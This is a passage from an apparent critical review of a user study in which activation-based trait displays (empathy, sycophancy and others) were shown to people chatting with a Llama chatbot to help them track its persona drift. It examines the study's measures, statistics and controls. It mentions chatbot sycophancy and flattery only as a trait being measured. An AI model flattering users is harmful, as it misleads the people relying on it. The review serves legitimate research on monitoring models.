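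People could produce this pattern just by learning to give less extreme ratings. Suppose every trait score is 0.3 away from zero. A participant rates every trait 0.8 away from zero, on the correct side for three traits and the wrong side for the other three. Her rating error is 0.85. She then sees a chart of modest values and halves all her ratings to 0.4. Her error falls to 0.50, although she is still on the wrong side for three traits. If she had left every slider at zero, her error would have been 0.30.

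The poor sign accuracy may also reflect a fault in the scores. Zero on a trait score doesn't reliably mark a neutral chatbot, so a person can be right that a chatbot is fairly warm and still disagree with the sign of its score. In the earlier 80-person study by Karny and colleagues, people's predictions correlated positively with the scores for every trait the team analysed. People who can tell which prompts will score higher but get the sign wrong half the time may well be placing neutral at a different point on the scale.

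### Why role-play made a difference

On the main measure, the display mostly benefited people whose second chat was with the role-play character (interaction between display and persona, *p* = .024). Karny and colleagues explain that this character varied more, so information about how it was changing was more useful. They conclude that companion apps and role-playing services stand to benefit most from such displays.

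The simulations support this explanation only modestly. A message written to bring out a trait moved the scores by an average of 0.23 for the assistant and 0.25 for the role-play character. The difference was statistically significant, but a character whose scores move 9% more is not much harder to follow. People also began with larger errors for the role-play character, which left more room for improvement. Each person had only one persona in the second chat, so the comparison uses groups of 40 to 45 people.

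The role-play prompt was also vaguer about how the chatbot would behave. Most users know what to expect from a formal, compliant assistant, but a character willing to adopt any role could behave in almost any way. If this difference in familiarity was what mattered, a display would help most where users have the fewest expectations, whether or not the chatbot drifts.

### Following the chatbot to its final state

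The comparison with the final score is the result most relevant to drift, because a person who had followed the chatbot's changes should know where it ended up. The live display did not significantly beat the fixed chart on this measure, even though the fixed chart contained no information about the conversation. A live display that helped people track drift should have had a clear advantage.

This is weak evidence that the live display has no such advantage. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations between the two groups, with a margin of error of about 0.31, but they don't show which group the gap favoured. If it favoured the live display, the true effect could be as large as the one on the main measure. With about 80 people in each group, the trial had only an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

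Karny and colleagues attribute the difference between the two measures to the structure of the task. Participants rated the chatbot after the whole conversation, so they formed an overall impression, for which the average score is the natural standard. To match the final score, they would have had to track the chatbot turn by turn. The team adds that this applies equally to all three groups.

The instruction to "rate the activation level" of each trait, now that participants had observed the conversation, was ambiguous. It could mean the level over the whole chat or the level at the end. Participants' ratings in the first chat were closer to the average scores than to the final ones, but this is weak evidence for the team's interpretation. A single turn's score varies more than an average does, so almost any steady rating would fit the average better.

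Participants also had good reason not to rely on the final score alone. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the user's latest message. If the trait scores behave similarly, a hurried goodbye as the timer ran out could shift all six.

Even so, estimating the average accurately is poor evidence of temporal specificity, which is how closely a person's trust follows changes from moment to moment. Suppose a chatbot's empathy score is 0.6 for six turns and −0.2 for the last four. The average is 0.28. A participant who rates it 0.28 has no error on the main measure, although the chatbot's score was never 0.28 and ended below zero. A participant who noticed the change and rated the chatbot −0.2 would have an error of 0.48, even though she followed the change as temporal specificity requires.

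Neither measure records when anyone noticed a change. To find this out, the researchers would have needed to collect ratings during the chat and count the turns between a change in the chatbot and a change in the ratings. They would also have needed to ask about trust or expected performance, because temporal specificity concerns what a person expects from a system, and a correct opinion about its empathy may not change that expectation.

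The alerts could also miss slow drift. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their rule compares only the latest two turns, and suggest describing how a trait has changed over the whole conversation. Under the present rule, a sycophancy score that rises by 0.05 every turn may never cause an alert, because another trait will usually have changed more.

### Confidence and trust

Before the first chat and after the second, participants rated on seven-point scales how well they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, how well they could predict its negative behaviour, and how much they trusted it. In the group without a display, participants' ratings of how well they could predict its behaviour rose by 0.41 points (*p* = .046) and their trust rose by 0.27 (*p* = .014). Neither rose significantly in the groups with a display. Karny and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the displays restrain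 overconfidence.

They report these changes only within each group, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between groups. Three ratings in three groups also allow nine tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below .05 would be about 37%. This trial therefore doesn't establish the overconfidence result, though it is a reasonable hypothesis to test in another trial.

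It is also unclear whether the control group's new confidence was misplaced. By the end, its members had spent twenty minutes with two versions of the chatbot, and they may have become better at predicting what it would write. The evidence that they were overconfident is that their rating error hadn't improved, but they had never seen a trait score, so they couldn't learn what the researchers would count as correct. Nobody judged the quality of the chatbot's answers, so the 0.27 rise in trust could have been an improvement or a mistake.

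### Scoring people against the display

Rating error is measured against the trait scores, as if they were the truth about the chatbot. The chart displays these same scores, so participants with a display had seen the answers, or at least closely related numbers, and the control group had not. If the chart had shown random numbers and rating error had been measured against those, participants with the chart would still have done better than the control group, who could only have guessed. A lower rating error therefore shows that participants took in information from the display, but it doesn't show that the display was accurate.

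Karny and colleagues respond to the objection that people merely copied the numbers by describing the rating after the chat as an integrative judgement, for which participants had to combine evidence from many turns. The display never showed an average that they could have copied.

The results partly support them. If people in the live group had copied the latest chart, their ratings would have matched the final scores almost perfectly, easily beating the fixed-chart group on that measure. That didn't happen, so the trial wasn't simply a test of whether people can copy numbers from one part of a screen to another.

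But a person can integrate the displayed readings without considering the chatbot's replies. A participant could click on empathy, see from the history panel that most of the dots lie a little to the unempathetic side, and set her slider there. She would do very well on the main measure. Even if the display showed random numbers, people who had watched ten readings would estimate their average better than people who had seen none. The live group also reported referring to the display more than the fixed-chart group did when making their ratings (*d* = 0.46). The rating form appeared in the chat area, and the paper doesn't specify whether the display was still visible beside it.

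The first chat, which lasted ten minutes, moved people's ratings further from the initial scores. Their ratings also matched the average scores no better than their predictions had matched the initial ones. Karny and colleagues infer that talking to a chatbot doesn't help people understand it. They would be right if the model's replies concealed its state, which is the situation an activation display is meant for. But the results would be the same if the replies gave a fair picture of the chatbot's behaviour and the scores did not.

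To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to judge the chatbot's behaviour independently of both the participant and the activations. For sycophancy, they could count how often the chatbot gives in to a false claim, as in the SPINE tests. For empathy, independent raters could read the transcripts.

Raters would also need checking. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) had two language models judge the empathy of replies from three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the judges' agreement was 0.70 to 0.84 for emotional warmth, but only −0.02 to 0.44 for how well a reply conveyed understanding of the person's situation. Six human volunteers did little better than chance at picking the warmer of two replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. A new reference score based on human ratings would be more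 independent than the trait score, but these results suggest it could also be noisy.

### Two participants who disagreed with the score

The case of participant P224 shows why the choice of reference matters. P224 found the chatbot kind, but the chatbot's empathy score stayed negative, so P224 was wrong by the trial's measure. If a display had persuaded P224 to call the chatbot unempathetic, the rating error would have fallen, and this would have counted as an improvement.

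The reading is open to doubt for several reasons. The most basic is that zero may not correspond to neutral, so a negative score doesn't guarantee that the chatbot was colder than neutral. A single score may also combine different kinds of empathy. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied three kinds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in the trial, and two other models. It built one direction for replies that acknowledge a person's feelings, one for replies that interpret the person's situation, and one for replies that ask questions and invite the person to say more.

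These directions partly opposed one another. In Llama, the cosine between the directions for questions and for interpretation was −0.45, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). When Ha and colleagues steered Llama towards asking questions, its score for questions rose by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its score for acknowledging feelings fell by 0.23. So a chatbot that asked thoughtful questions might seem kind to a user and still score low on a direction that mostly reflects expressions of sympathy.

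The same study found that giving the model a persona through a system prompt changed its empathy scores substantially, but only about 3% of the resulting change in activations lay along the three directions. This suggests that the directions miss most of a persona's effect on empathy, though the evidence is limited because a persona changes much besides empathy. The trial derived its empathy vector differently, by contrasting instructions to be compassionate with instructions to be detached, so the vector may capture more of a system prompt's effect.

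A further reason is that the software builds the vector from the model's responses but applies it to the last token before a response begins. Jisun compared an empathy direction read before the response with one built from the response's tokens. The cosine between them was 0.13 to 0.20 in the three models, so they were nearly at right angles. If the same were true of the trial's empathy vector, the display would have measured the model's state before the response with a direction suited to the response itself.

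Unlike the trial's directions, however, Jisun's came from example conversations in which a counsellor had shown a lot of empathy or very little, so the reading before the reply may have reflected the model's representation of someone else's empathy. In Karny and colleagues' own validation, the score also rose as a system prompt requested more empathy, even at that last token. None of this proves that P224 was right. But P224 had read the replies, and whether a reply is kind depends partly on its effect on the reader, so the disagreement is at least as much evidence against the reading as against P224's judgment.

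The reading for participant P146 may have been accurate but misleadingly labeled. The empathy score fell and stayed low after P146 asked the question about a retirement account. A question about contribution limits calls for facts, and a model about to supply them may well be in a different state from one about to console somebody. The subject had a similar influence in the conversations that Lu and colleagues tracked, where readings in therapy and philosophy sometimes began low, before the conversation had time to drift.

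The chart described P146's chatbot as "unempathetic", which suggests a fault, but the chatbot may simply have had no occasion for empathy. The rating scale has the same weakness, because it runs from unempathetic to empathetic with no option for a trait that didn't come up. A participant who set the slider to zero for that reason would have reported accurately what happened, but been scored as having an error of about 0.5.

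The trial may also contain opposite cases, where a user thought a chatbot was being honest while it flattered her, and the score correctly showed the flattery. Rating error can't distinguish these from cases like P224's, because it falls whenever a user's rating moves towards the score. Finding out which kind was more common would require the transcripts.

### No sham display and no preregistration

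Giving the control group a list of definitions was sensible because everyone then had the same vocabulary, so the display groups didn't do better just because they had learned what "sycophantic" means. But, as in the 80-person study, nobody saw a sham display with another participant's scores. People would learn from such a display how extreme the scores usually are, but nothing about their own conversation. If it reduced rating error as much as the real display, the improvement would have come from learning the scale rather than learning about the chatbot.

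Comparing the live display with the fixed chart partly addresses this problem, since both groups saw real scores on the same kind of chart. But the live group saw many more scores, which gave them more chances to learn the usual range. They also reported checking the display more often (*d* = 0.68), as people probably would with any chart that moves and pulses.

Karny and colleagues did not preregister the trial, though they recommend preregistering replications. Doing so would have committed the team to a main measure before anyone saw the results. The team says its two comparisons, any display against none and live against fixed, were planned in advance and so needed no correction for multiple tests. But they made each comparison on four measures, and the live display significantly beat the fixed chart on only one, with a *p*-value of .037, or .018 after adjusting for people's accuracy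 in the first chat.

A strict correction for the three ratings made after the chat would require a p-value below .017. That is rather harsh, since the three measures use the same ratings and overlap heavily. Still, the evidence that any display is better than none is considerably stronger than the evidence that a live display is better than a fixed one. The advantage of having a display appears on every measure of rating error, although all of these measures use the same questionable reference.

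No independent team appears to have repeated the trial or published a critique of it. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, a survey of interfaces that expose a model's internals, but two of the four authors also worked on the trial. They classify the display as a decision-support tool that lets users inspect the model without steering it. They also caution that steering vectors, which are built much like the trial's trait vectors, work inconsistently on material unlike the data they came from.

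According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, explanations are particularly effective when users ask for them or when a system has violated their expectations. The trial's alerts appeared after every turn, whether or not anything unexpected had happened. Alerts that appeared only when a score left its usual range might hold people's attention better and would give them a reason to look at a particular reply.

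### What people did with the answers

The trial did not measure reliance. Participants had no task or decision to make, so the researchers couldn't record whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The researchers also didn't record whether participants checked the chatbot's answers elsewhere, asked it to be more candid, or wanted to stop the conversation when a reading looked bad. Participants couldn't stop early because everyone had to chat for the full ten minutes.

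Karny and colleagues argue that more accurate expectations directly affect safety, because users can then anticipate unsafe replies, adjust how they interact and keep a critical distance. These effects are plausible, and the trial could have tested each of them. Experiments on other displays for language models give reason for caution, because people often changed their opinion of a system without using its answers more selectively.

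Participants also had little at stake. They were paid a fixed amount to chat about a subject of their own choosing and didn't need to rely on anything the chatbot wrote, so trust in Lee and See's sense was hardly involved. A user deciding whether to stop taking a medicine might look at a sycophancy reading much more carefully, or might be too worried to look at it.
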